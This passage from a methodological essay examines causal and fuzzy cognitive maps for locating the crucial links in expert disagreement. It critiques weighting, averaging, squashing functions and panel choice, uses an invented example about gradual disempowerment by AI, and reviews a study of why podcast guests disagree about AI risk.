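| Merger→IT systems | 0.528 | 20 | 0.253 | 9 |

Merger→responsibility is the most disputed link and also the one with the largest effect on the results, so the variance of the ratings alone would have been enough to identify it. The two rankings differ further down. New tasks→collaboration is seventh by variance but second by its effect on the results. Employees agreed more about merger→IT systems than about any other link in the ranking, yet settling it would affect the results slightly more than settling merger→job satisfaction, the third most disputed link. Septer and colleagues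 conclude that discussing a link with little disagreement can be worthwhile if many paths run through it.

They also report that two links can matter together when neither matters alone. By their figures, agreement on merger→job satisfaction would leave a variance of 0.255, agreement on merger→collaboration would leave 0.253, and agreement on both would leave only 0.102. The published formula can't produce a drop that large. Each of these links lies only on paths to productivity and quality, and each path counts for a tenth of one goal's total effect. Given those weights and the separate figures, agreement on both would have to leave a variance between about 0.22 and 0.24. The 0.102 figure therefore looks like a mistake or the result of a calculation the paper doesn't describe.

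Links can still interact in principle, which is a good reason to test pairs. In a panel of only Experts 1 and 3, agreement on S→N would raise the variance from 0.009 to 0.067, and agreement on A→V would raise it to 0.099. Agreement on both would raise it only to 0.022, because the effects of the two changes partly offset each other.

### Loops and verbal ratings

The method can't handle feedback loops, because a path could go round a loop forever. Septer and colleagues reply that people rarely draw them. Only one came up in their interviews, between job satisfaction and quality of output, and the employee who drew it said the effect ran mainly from satisfaction to quality. Axelrod had also found few loops in politicians' maps. But Septer and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers think loops are common in real life and that a map without any should raise questions. Their questionnaire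 couldn't settle the matter, because its 22 links formed no loop. This restriction is serious for gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues rely on loops such as the one between economic power and policy.

Multiplying weights also assumes that a "strong" effect, coded as 3, is exactly three times a "weak" one, but the employees had only chosen phrases such as "slightly increase" and "strongly increase". Septer and colleagues admit that nobody has defined what these phrases mean in reality and that the task is hard, but they reply that respondents seemed able to answer and that the total result correlated with attitude as expected.

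That reply is only partly convincing, because other codings might have given a similar correlation. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that treating such answers as exact quantities can produce false effects, hide real ones and even make the group with the lower average appear to have the higher one. Combining several ratings doesn't remove the problem. In *Modelling Multicriteria Value Interactions with Reasoning Maps*, Rodrigues, Montibeller and colleagues object that researchers often convert the verbal strengths in causal maps into numbers arbitrarily, and they propose deriving the numbers from a structured series of qualitative judgements instead.

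The invented example is sensitive to this choice. Here is the share of the variance that agreement on each link would remove with different codings of "weak", "moderate" and "strong":

| Coding | Agreement on S→N | Agreement on A→V |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (signs only) | 67% | 67% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 76% | 34% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 55% | 44% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 27% | 62% |

If a strong effect is nine times a weak one, A→V becomes the crucial link, even though no expert has changed an answer. This is because Expert 3's path through AI advice has only strong links, while that expert's other paths each contain a weak one. If only signs are used, the two links tie. Osoba and Kosko found less sensitivity when they reduced their own map to signs, which changed the share of scenarios ending in peace only from about 20 to about 15 per cent. But they were studying the predictions of one map, and small changes in several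 experts' conclusions can change which link matters most.

Researchers who use the method should therefore try several codings. If the same link ranks first each time, the experts' choice of words probably doesn't explain its rank. If the top link changes, the researchers could ask the experts how much larger a strong effect is than a weak one.

### Combining the paths

Averaging the paths is also a choice. Septer and colleagues wanted a total effect that stays within the original scale and doesn't grow merely because a map has more paths. The usual rule in linear causal models, as *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) explains, is to add the direct effect to the sum of the products along all the indirect paths. Adding is more natural when the paths represent separate mechanisms, since someone who sees three ways for people to lose influence usually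 has more reason to worry than someone who sees one.

Adding and averaging give the same crucial link when there is a single goal and a fixed list, because every expert's average has the same denominator. They can give different links when there are several goals. The merger questionnaire allowed two indirect paths from the merger to collaboration, three to job satisfaction, and ten each to productivity and quality, so averaging gave each path to collaboration five times as much weight as a path to productivity.

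Averaging the paths to each goal probably explains the most surprising ranking in the study, where new tasks→collaboration had a larger effect than new tasks→job satisfaction despite having about half the variance. Each link lies on exactly three paths, so the number of paths can't explain the difference. But a path that ends at collaboration counts for half of that goal's total effect, while one that ends at job satisfaction counts for a third. Adding the paths instead might well have put new tasks→job satisfaction, the more disputed link, ahead.

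The researchers also left direct links out of the total effect. The questionnaire asked employees how the merger had affected each goal, and the researchers treated the answers as overall judgements to check their calculations against. The answers and the calculated effects had correlations between 0.58 and 0.76, which suggests that the calculations capture something real. But because direct links are left out, an employee's rating of merger→job satisfaction has no influence on the calculated effect of the merger on job satisfaction. The link counts only as a step towards productivity and quality, so its low rank is largely a result of the formula. If employees did give an overall judgement, it already includes the effect of new tasks on their satisfaction, which the calculation then counts again as a separate path to productivity.

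An older rule, which Septer and colleagues attribute to Kosko, makes a path only as strong as its weakest link. They reject it because it ignores every other link in the path. *Qualitative operators for Reasoning Maps* (Montibeller and Belton, 2007) discusses several ways to combine verbal strengths without turning them into quantities. Such rules require less from the experts, but they may not give an overall result when some paths are positive and others negative, as Expert 1's are.

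In the invented example, S→N remains the crucial link if each path is only as strong as its weakest link and the researcher still averages the paths. It doesn't if each expert's conclusion comes from their strongest path alone:

| Link on which all agree | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.00 | +0.22 | −3.00 | 1.81 |
| S→N | −1.11 | −1.11 | −3.00 | 0.79 |
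| A→V | −2.00 | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.65 |

Under this rule A→V is crucial, because Expert 3's whole conclusion depends on it. Some people do focus on the one mechanism that worries them most and give little thought to the others. But Septer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ignore several moderate paths in favour of one strong one. The best test would be to ask the experts separately for their overall conclusions and see which rule best reproduces them.

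The problem also occurs in simulations. *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* (2016) describes a workshop in which 13 people from industry, local authorities and non-governmental organisations built one map together. The researchers ran the map with different calculation rules and got inconsistent results. Changing the rule often affected the results more than changing the map did.

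### What the experts would agree on

The search assumes that a group discussing a link will settle on its average rating. Septer and colleagues call the average a natural reference point, but add that researchers could instead use the most common rating or the view of a group of specialists. However, *Belief places and spaces* (2019), drawing on the work of the psychologist Serge Moscovici, explains that a group may compromise on the average but may also organise its discussion around two opposing positions, which moves the average towards one of them.

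For S→N, a compromise at −1.67 seems an especially odd prediction. The dispute is about whether the effect exists, so good evidence would more likely persuade one side than leave everyone in between. The researcher can calculate these outcomes too:

| Everyone's rating of S→N | Experts 1 and 2 | Expert 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (Expert 1 persuades the others) | −1.26 | −1.67 | 0.037 |
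| −1.67 (the average) | −0.67 | −1.37 | 0.110 |
| 0 (Expert 2 persuades the others) | +0.07 | −1.00 | 0.256 |

Agreement on S→N would leave less variance than agreement on A→V in every case. Agreement on A→V would leave a variance of 0.300 if everyone adopted the average, 0.348 if everyone adopted +1 and 0.365 if everyone adopted −3. S→N is therefore the better link to resolve whichever expert's value the group adopts, but the group's conclusion depends on that value. If everyone adopts Expert 1's value for S→N, all three experts expect a clear loss of influence, but if everyone adopts Expert 2's, only Expert 3 does.

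The table also shows why agreement is a poor guide to truth. The experts would end up closest together if they all accepted −3, but that is no evidence for −3. A confident speaker could produce the same convergence with a bad argument. Septer and colleagues point out that a politician who knew voters' maps could calculate which links to persuade them about to win support for a policy. The calculation would work equally well if the politician were wrong.

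If all three experts adopted the average rating for each of the six links, each would reach a total effect of −0.69, but the average of their present conclusions is −0.88. *Ecosystems in the Mind*, a study of wetlands in the Kızılırmak Delta in Turkey, reports the same effect when merging people's fuzzy cognitive maps. The merged map gave different results from running the individual maps and adding up their outputs.

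People who agree on every link may still disagree about the conclusion, because they can want different things. Septer and colleagues had no data on how much each employee cared about each goal, so they gave all four goals equal weight. They acknowledge that two people with identical maps could disagree about a merger if one cared more about productivity and the other about quality.

The same could happen with AI. Two people could both accept Expert 1's map, with its effect of −1.26 on people's ability to steer society, and agree that AI will have an effect of +2 on material comfort. If one of them cares three times as much about steering society as about comfort, the weighted average for that person is −0.44. If the other has the reverse priorities, it is +1.19. The first would want to slow the process down and the second would welcome it, and no discussion of causes would change that. Experts'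 priorities shouldn't affect their estimates of whether people will lose influence, but they matter when deciding what to do about it.

Septer and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether discussing crucial links reduces conflict. Part of a group would discuss the issue freely, while the rest would discuss the links the calculation picked out. If conflict fell further in the second part, the method would have proved useful. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Stokman's publication list, *Articles, contributions to readers and book reviews*, runs to 2022 and doesn't include one. So the method can predict which agreement would bring calculated conclusions together, but there is still no evidence that discussion would produce that agreement, or that people's actual opinions would then converge.

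The experiment would benefit from a third group that discusses the links with the largest variance. Without this group, an improvement might only show that focused discussion works better than unfocused discussion.

### Who is on the panel

A crucial link is a property of a particular group of people. With the original coding and the averaging rule, each combination of the three experts gives these results:

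| Panel | Variance before agreement | Crucial link | Variance after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 | 0.444 | S→N | 0 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.576 | A→V | 0.124 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | 0.009 | S→A | 0.001 |
| All three | 0.458 | S→N | 0.110 |

Each pair has a different crucial link. A conference organiser who invited Experts 2 and 3 would conclude that the crucial disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over AI advice, while one who invited Experts 1 and 2 would conclude that it is over whether states and firms still need people. Each would be right about the two experts they invited. Larger panels have the same problem if the organiser recruits mainly from one profession or school of thought. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation with each expert left out in turn, and to be suspicious of any link that is crucial only when one particular expert is included.

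Small changes in the ratings are less of a problem in this example. If Expert 2 rated S→N at −1 instead of 0, the variance before agreement would fall from 0.458 to 0.220, but S→N would still be the crucial link.

The panel of Experts 1 and 3 shows a more basic limitation. The two experts reach almost the same conclusion, so S→A ranks first because splitting the difference on that link happens to bring their numbers slightly closer. Their main dispute is about A→V, but agreement on it would increase the variance more than tenfold, so a researcher looking for ways to reduce disagreement would put it near the bottom of the list.

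But A→V matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do. If a convincing study showed that AI advice helps citizens a little, and Expert 3 changed their rating of A→V from −3 to +1, their conclusion would move from −1.44 to −0.11. Expert 1's conclusion wouldn't change. The two experts, who had seemed to agree, would then be nearly as far apart as Experts 1 and 2 are now. A researcher can spot this possibility in advance by comparing the strengths of the experts' individual paths as well as their totals. The strength of S→A→V→H is +0.22 for Expert 1 and −3 for Expert 3.

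## Feedback loops and simulated behaviour

The crucial-link method excludes feedback loops, but several accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on them. A researcher can run a map with loops as a simulation to find out what it implies, then compare experts by the outcomes of their simulations as well as by the links they drew.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A feedback loop is balancing if it counteracts a change and reinforcing if it amplifies it. *On non-monotonic steady state response curves* (2026) defines a loop's sign as the product of the signs of its links, so a loop with an even number of negative links is reinforcing and one with an odd number is balancing.

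Suppose Expert 1 adds the link H→S with a weight of −2, because people who steer society would use some of that influence to slow the spread of AI. This one link turns all three paths from S to H into loops. If the other two experts accept it as well, they get these loops:

| Loop | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→N→H→S | reinforcing | no loop | reinforcing |
| S→N→V→H→S | reinforcing | no loop | reinforcing |
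| S→A→V→H→S | balancing | balancing | reinforcing |

In the loop S→N→H→S, AI does more of the work, so states and firms need people less. People then have less influence over society and can do less to slow AI, so they lose further influence faster. Expert 1's original map was a one-way chain without this acceleration. The new link closes the loop, but it adds at most 2/120, or 0.017, to a distance ratio, which is less than Expert 2 adds by giving S→N a value of zero.

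The dispute over A→V also becomes more serious. If AI advice helps citizens, as Experts 1 and 2 believe, the loop through A is a safeguard, because more AI leads to better-informed citizens who can restrain it. If Expert 3 is right, the same loop makes the problem worse.

Balancing loops also appear in writing about AI. *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) uses a language model to draw a causal map from a newspaper essay by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. In one of the map's loops, growth in human cognition leads to more interaction with AI, which in turn reduces human cognition.

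When a map contains both kinds of loop, as Expert 1's does, the researcher can't tell from the signs alone which loop is stronger. The researcher also needs the links' weights and a rule for passing changes along the links.

### How to run a fuzzy cognitive map

In a fuzzy cognitive map, each concept has a value that changes in steps. The usual update rule, in the form Osoba and Kosko give, is:

Cⱼ(t + 1) = f( C₁(t) × e₁ⱼ + C₂(t) × e₂ⱼ + … + Cₙ(t) × eₙⱼ + Iⱼ(t) )

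Cⱼ(t) is the value of concept j at step t, eᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from concept i to concept j, and Iⱼ is any input from outside the map. The function f is the squashing function, which keeps the result within a fixed range however large the sum gets. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) compares the common choices:

| Squashing function | Possible values | Can it produce chaos? |
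|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | 0 or 1 | No |
| Three-valued | −1, 0 or 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−cx)) | between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic tangent, tanh(cx) | between −1 and 1 | Yes |

The number c sets how steep the function is. A run can settle at a fixed point, where the values stop changing, or into a repeating cycle of several states. It can also be chaotic, meaning the values keep changing and never repeat.

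Osoba and Kosko illustrate a cycle with a small two-valued map of dolphin behaviour. A shark appears, the dolphins cluster and flee, they tire, they rest, and the resting dolphins attract a shark. These four states repeat indefinitely. If the researcher keeps the shark present, the map settles into a three-state cycle instead.

Clamping a concept means keeping it at a fixed value. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, distinguish it from pulsing, which sets the value at one step and then lets the map run freely. In the example, a researcher who clamped S at a high level to represent advanced AI would override the link H→S and so cut the loops they wanted to study.

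### The example with and without the loop

The runs below use these settings:

- Each rating is divided by three, so S→N becomes −1 and H→S becomes −0.67.
- Values run from −1 to 1, with 0 as today's level.
- The squashing function is tanh(cx), with c set to 1 or 2.
- All concepts update at the same moment, and none keeps any of its previous value.
- A one-off push starts S at 1 and everything else at 0. A lasting push starts everything at 0 and gives S an outside input of 0.5 at every step.

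Here is Expert 1's map with the link H→S, after a one-off push with c at 2:

| Step | S | N | A | V | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.96 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.84 |
| 4 | 0.81 | −0.93 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| End | 0.87 | −0.94 | 0.52 | −0.91 | −0.99 |

At step 1, for example, N is tanh(2 × −1 × 1), or −0.96. At step 3 the loss of influence reaches S, and AI starts to spread again without any further push. After a few more rounds the values settle at a fixed point where people have almost no influence. Without the link H→S, the map behaves the same way up to step 2, but S then stays at 0 and every concept returns to today's level by step 4.

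The final value of H depends on the push and on c:

| Push on S | c | H without the loop | H with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off | 2 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Lasting | 1 | −0.49 | −0.63 |
| Lasting | 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

So the new link can make a temporary loss permanent, deepen a loss by about a third, or make almost no difference. In the last row, the link has little effect because the lasting push has already taken H close to its lower limit.

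The two results for a one-off push differ because the loops shrink a change in one case and amplify it in the other. With c at 1, multiplying the weights along each loop gives +0.44 for S→N→H→S, +0.44 for S→N→V→H→S and −0.05 for the balancing loop. Together, the loops return a small change in S at 0.84 of its original size, so the change eventually fades. Raising c strengthens every link, and above about 1.05 the change grows with each pass. Whether Expert 1's map predicts a permanent loss of influence therefore depends on the value of c, which Expert 1 never saw.

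### Comparing experts by where their maps end up

To compare two maps by behaviour, a researcher starts both from the same state, runs them until they settle, and measures the distance between their end states. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, give a formula that also covers cycles:

ε = √[ (D₀² + D₁² + … + D²₍K₋₁₎) / K ]

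K is the number of steps in the longer of the two cycles. Dₖ is the straight-line distance between the two maps' states k steps into the comparison, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all concepts. For two fixed points, K is 1 and ε is the distance between them.

If all three experts accept H→S, and c is 2, a one-off push to S or to A gives these results:

| Concept pushed | Final H for Experts 1, 2 and 3 | Distance 1–2 | Distance 1–3 | Distance 2–3 |
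|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −0.99, 0, −0.99 | 1.92 | 0.44 | 2.06 |
| A | +0.99, 0, −0.99 | 1.92 | 3.96 | 2.06 |

After a push to S, Experts 1 and 3 are by far the closest pair, although the distance ratio put Experts 1 and 2 closest. Their total effects show the same pattern. Most of the 0.44 distance between Experts 1 and 3 comes from A, because Expert 3 thinks AI's spread makes people rely on its advice much more. Their dispute over whether that advice helps or harms citizens adds little to this distance, because V ends up low in both maps.

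Pushing A reveals the difference between the two experts. In Expert 1's map, more use of AI advice helps citizens press their government, people slow AI down, and the reinforcing loops then work in people's favour. In Expert 3's map, the same push ends in a loss. The distance between the two outcomes rises to 3.96, out of a possible 4.47. Comparing behaviour can therefore identify the mechanism that two experts disagree about even when they share a conclusion, but only if the researcher pushes the intermediate concepts as well as the one under debate. With five concepts, that means five runs per expert.

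Adigun and colleagues wanted instead to decide how much weight to give each expert in a combined map, depending on the question. Borrowing from the law of evidence, they treat an expert's answer as more relevant if it would change the combined answer more, so an expert whose end state is further from the group's gets more weight. They run a "posterior" map for each expert rather than comparing the experts' own maps directly. By analogy with Bayes' theorem, they calculate this map by multiplying the expert's matrix by the expert's weight and by the inverse of the combined matrix, and it may have different links from the original.

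For a test, they created seven synthetic experts from a published map of 13 factors in ischaemic stroke. Each link had an 80 per cent chance of keeping its sign, a 10 per cent chance of flipping it and a 10 per cent chance of disappearing. They then multiplied the result by 0.95 and added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to every possible link between two different concepts.

These changes altered the maps' behaviour considerably. Five of the seven maps could end in a repeating cycle of two to five steps, while the other two had only fixed points. When all seven started with equal weights, their relevance weights across four starting states ranged from 0.084 to 0.197, where an equal share would be 0.143. In another run, with unequal starting weights, the ordinary combined map predicted no stroke risk from ageing, while the map with relevance weights predicted a continuing risk. The second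 prediction is clearly medically sounder, but this is one case, and giving outliers more weight would help much less if the outlier were wrong.

Synthetic experts are useful for checking that a calculation works, but they can't show whether it measures disagreement between people. All seven started from one map, used the same 13 concepts and differed by independent random errors, whereas real experts choose different concepts and tend to share the assumptions of their field. Synthetic experts also have no opinions of their own about the outcome, so nobody could check whether a large distance between end states corresponds to a disagreement that two people would recognise.

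The formula also needs a change before anyone uses it to compare experts. Adigun and colleagues allow the two cycles to be aligned so that the distance is as large as possible, which means identical maps can get a distance above 0. With the three-valued squashing function, Expert 2's map enters an eight-step cycle, and comparing this cycle with a copy of itself shifted by four steps gives a distance of 2. Choosing the alignment with the smallest distance would give the correct value of 0.

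A little evidence comes from maps that weren't generated at random. In *The Agentic Leash*, a person and a language model each mapped the same paragraph about AI hallucinations. The person drew four concepts and five links, and the model drew five concepts and six links. On the four concepts they shared, both maps settled into the same two-step cycle. This resembles the case of the two textbook models that had few links in common but the same loops, though one paragraph is limited evidence.

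### When the signs are enough

Experts find it easier to give signs than strengths, so it would help if the signs alone determined a map's behaviour. Osoba and Kosko argue that the same expert may give different strengths on different occasions. They call the difficulty of stating strengths an "articulation burden", a term from earlier work.

Osoba and Kosko's Thucydides-trap map has 17 concepts and follows Graham Allison's account of relations between the United States and China. Reducing the map's weights to signs lowered the share of starting conditions that ended in peace from 19.3 to 14.7 per cent. In both versions, peace tended to occur with the same conditions, including geographical distance, nuclear deterrence and a shared culture. Osoba and Kosko counted every starting condition equally, however implausible, so these percentages are not probabilities of peace.

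They consider the map reasonably robust. That seems fair for its general tendency towards war, but the number of peaceful outcomes fell by about a quarter. At least 4.6 per cent of the starting conditions led to a different outcome, and the figure could be higher if some runs changed from war to peace and others from peace to war.

The map is also a favourable case because, according to its matrix, it has only five loops, all of them reinforcing. Four link two concepts that increase each other, such as fear and China's military posture, and the fifth is a positive link from war to itself. There are no balancing loops, so the result never depends on the relative strengths of loops that work in opposite directions. More recent maps of Allison's argument gave similar results. Panda and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 draw maps from sections of his essay, and seven of the eight maps in their study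 predicted some type of war when they clamped the rising power's ambition on. But some of the eight are mixtures or transformations of the others, and all come from one essay, so this is mainly evidence that Allison's argument points towards war however it is divided.

*Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) explains when signs alone determine the direction of an effect. The direction is certain if every path from one concept to another has the same overall sign; otherwise, it depends on the paths' strengths. Expert 3's paths from S to H are all negative, so anyone who accepts the signs must expect a loss of influence. Expert 1 has two negative paths and one positive path, so the same signs could lead to a gain if the strengths were different.

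Signs are less helpful for deciding whether a loss will grow or fade. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review, gives conditions under which the signs alone rule out runaway growth in ecological models. The conditions are that no concept reinforces itself, no two concepts directly reinforce each other, and no loop has three or more links. A map of gradual disempowerment would rarely meet the last condition. The example doesn't meet it, and its one-off push can either fade or become permanent with the same signs.

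### Objections to simulated behaviour

The choice of squashing function can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a researcher uses the two-valued function and clamps S on in Expert 1's map. N switches off and A switches on. A then switches on V, which switches on H. The map now predicts that people will steer society, the opposite of what Expert 1 believes. This happens because "off" has a value of 0, so a concept that is off has no effect on the others, and losing N can't lower any of them. One remedy, which Osoba and Kosko trace to the first paper on fuzzy cognitive maps, is to add an opposite for each concept, such as "states and firms can do without people", but this doubles the size of the map.

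The steepness of the function also matters, as the threshold of 1.05 shows. *Short-term Cognitive Networks, Flexible Reasoning and Nonsynaptic Learning* (2018) notes that the slope of the sigmoid can strongly affect whether a map settles. In Expert 2's map, the only loop is too weak to sustain a change when the slope c is 2, but the values go up and down forever when c is above about 2.12.

Some researchers use a different update rule, in which each concept's new value depends partly on its current one. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) describes one version. If the example used this rule with c at 2, S would stay at about 0.96 after a one-off push even without the link H→S. The loss of influence would then be permanent with or without the loop, so the simulation would no longer show that permanence requires one.

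The starting state affects where some maps settle, but not others. *Global stability of fuzzy cognitive maps* (2023) explains that a globally stable map reaches the same fixed point from every starting state. Expert 1's looped map is globally stable when c is 1. When c is 2, it has at least two fixed points, one where people lose nearly all their influence and a mirror image where they gain it. A researcher who tried only one starting state would miss at least one of them.

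The steps of a run don't correspond to years, either. Every link takes one step, whether it represents a change in people's reading habits or the slow decline of a tax base. With the three-valued function, Expert 2's cycle lasts eight steps because its loop has four links. If Expert 2 split one of these links in two, the cycle would last ten steps, even though the expert's view of the world would be the same. Such a run therefore can't support a claim about when people will lose influence.

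Perhaps the most serious problem is that the experts rated links one at a time and were never asked about the simulated behaviour. The push to A, for instance, implied that a brief rise in the use of AI advice would leave people with lasting control over society. Expert 1 would probably find this absurd, but it follows from the ratings and the settings. Panda and colleagues point out that authors who describe causes and effects may not realise that their descriptions define a feedback system. They see this as a reason to run the maps, since a person can't easily work out the consequences unaided. This is a good reason to show experts the results, but it does little to justify attributing those results to the experts.

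### What sensitivity tests can settle

A researcher can at least check which results depend on the settings. In the example, that means repeating the runs with several values of c, different starting states and squashing functions, and slightly different ratings. Some results are robust. Expert 3's map, for instance, never predicts a gain in influence after a push to S, whatever the value of c. The prediction of permanent loss is much more sensitive to the settings. With c at 1, the effect of a one-off push fades in Expert 1's map, but the push would cause a lasting loss if the expert rated any one of H→S, V→H or N→H as strong instead of moderate.

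For larger maps, researchers can keep the sign of every link and vary all the strengths at random. *Network approaches for formalizing conceptual models in ecosystem-based management* (Reum, Kelble and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard version. The computer draws a strength between 0.01 and 1 for each link, keeps the resulting model if it is stable, and repeats this until it has 10,000 stable models. If P of these T models predict an increase in some concept and N predict a decrease, the sign agreement is (P − N)/T. A value near 1 or −1 means that the direction of change hardly depends on the strengths, and a value near 0 means that the signs alone don't determine it.

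A study of gradual disempowerment should keep unstable models, because they include those in which a small loss of influence keeps growing, which is the possibility that experts dispute. Discarding unstable models makes more sense for a fishery that has existed for centuries. The researcher should report what share of the models are unstable.

Reum and colleagues also tested how much the choice of method matters. They ran models of three coastal systems in the United States as sign-only models, as fuzzy cognitive maps and as Bayesian networks, a type of probability model that doesn't allow loops. Depending on the system and the scenario, all three methods agreed on the direction of change for only 32 to 65 per cent of the concepts. The sign-only models and the fuzzy cognitive maps, which both allow loops, agreed on 52 to 92 per cent.

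The three methods disagreed, for example, about the blue king crab around the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea. More trawling kills crabs, but it also kills the cod and halibut that eat young crabs. The sign-only model predicted more crabs and the other two predicted slightly fewer. Reum and colleagues recommend using all three methods where possible and trusting results more when the methods agree.

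A few extra interview questions could show which settings match an expert's beliefs, which no sensitivity test can do. The researcher might ask, "If AI stopped spreading tomorrow, would people recover the influence they had lost?" If Expert 1 says yes, the runs that end in permanent loss misrepresent that expert's view, and the researcher should lower c or check the ratings in the loop. Asking how long each effect would take, and whether it could be reversed, would also base some of the simulation's dynamics on the expert's answers.

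## What studies of disagreement about AI risk have found

In the main studies of why people disagree about AI risk, one team broke down arguments that people had made in public interviews, and others asked forecasters and AI experts which future events would change their minds. These studies did not compare signed and weighted maps, but they are relevant to causal maps because their results give some idea of how much of the disagreement is about causes.

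### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in episodes 1 to 493 (April 2018 to March 2026). The podcast features long interviews, many with AI researchers and technology founders. Language models summarised each guest's remarks, identified the conclusions and listed the premises behind each one. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each.

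The models sorted the premises into five kinds. The examples in this table come from the invented dispute, not from the podcast:

| Kind | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Many governments rely heavily on taxes on wages |
| Forecast | What will happen | AI will do most office work by 2040 |
| Causal | What affects what | If states need people less, citizens lose leverage over government |
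| Definitional | What a term covers | Someone who follows an AI adviser's suggestion is still steering |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Comfort without influence is a bad future |

An expert could draw only the causal premise as a link on a map. The forecast is about how far S will rise, and two experts with identical maps can disagree about that.

Koçak and colleagues looked more closely at three topics: the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence, its effect on jobs, and its effect on human relationships. For each topic, the models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and judged whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs were incompatible, compared with 37 per cent of the pairs on jobs and 26 per cent on relationships. Someone can believe, for example, both that AI companions relieve loneliness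 and that companies could use them to manipulate people, so an optimist and a pessimist may have been talking about different things.

In the incompatible pairs, the models looked for divergences, the points at which the two lines of reasoning conflict. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers had settled another one, and otherwise it is a root. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers catastrophic risks from AI manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. The models found seven divergences between them, including three roots:

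- Will AI advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can well-behaved AI systems stop the ones that go rogue? (causal)
- People have found countermeasures to earlier technologies, but does that record apply to a disaster with no second chance? (factual)

The other four all depend on the forecast about gradual progress. One of them is whether developers can reliably make AI systems obey people.

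### Which disputes are more common than expected

Causal disputes might be common only because speakers use many causal premises. Koçak and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline, the share of each kind of dispute they would expect if every premise were equally likely to cause one. For a single pair, it is:

baseline for a kind = premises of that kind in both arguments / all premises in both arguments

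LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments contain 23 premises between them, which gives:

| Kind | Premises | Baseline | Roots | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 12 | 52% | 1 | 33% |
| Causal | 7 | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| Forecast | 3 | 13% | 1 | 33% |
| Definitional | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| Evaluative | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

In this pair, forecasts caused more than their share of the disagreement and facts caused less than theirs. The next table gives the averages over all pairs with at least one divergence. Each cell shows the percentage of roots, with the baseline in brackets. The published figures omit a few of the smaller values, which can be calculated from the rest.

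| Kind of dispute | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Factual | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Evaluative | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 29.6 (25.6) |
| Definitional | 4.1 (5.5) | 0.2 (2.5) | 10.5 (4.1) |

Causal disputes and forecasts make up about two thirds of the roots on existential risk. On jobs, nearly half of the roots are forecasts, largely because speakers disagree about whether new jobs will replace the lost ones, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Disputes about values and definitions play a larger part on relationships, where speakers argue about what counts as a real human connection. But that comparison uses only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither value disputes nor definitional disputes are significantly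 above their baselines.

Koçak and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling conclusions instead of pairs, because each conclusion appears in many pairs. This avoids the problem that overlapping pairs caused in the cod fishery study. On existential risk, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the excess of causal disputes is 6.4 to 16.9 percentage points, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

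The low share of factual disputes is less surprising than it looks against the baseline. People often mention a fact because they expect listeners to accept it, so there is little reason to expect factual premises to be as contentious as others.

A causal map would directly show about 40 per cent of the root disputes on existential risk. It might show more of the disputes on jobs than the table suggests, because whether a claim counts as causal or as a forecast depends partly on its wording. For example, "AI will create as many jobs as it destroys" is a forecast, but the speaker probably holds a causal belief much like Expert 2's zero for S→N. An interviewer could ask about that belief and add it to the map.

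Causal maps would still leave out disputes about values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of the four root disagreements between them are causal: whether the gains will spread widely, and whether the labour market will recover without government action. The other two concern whether the transition is desirable overall, and whether it calls for urgent policy even if most people benefit. Altman and Dalio could agree on both causal questions and still want different policies.

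### How reliable the coding is

Two language models carried out each step independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. To check the results, two doctoral students first identified the conclusions and premises in 30 summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. Both students accepted 196 of 200 lines of reasoning without reservation, and neither found anything the models had invented.

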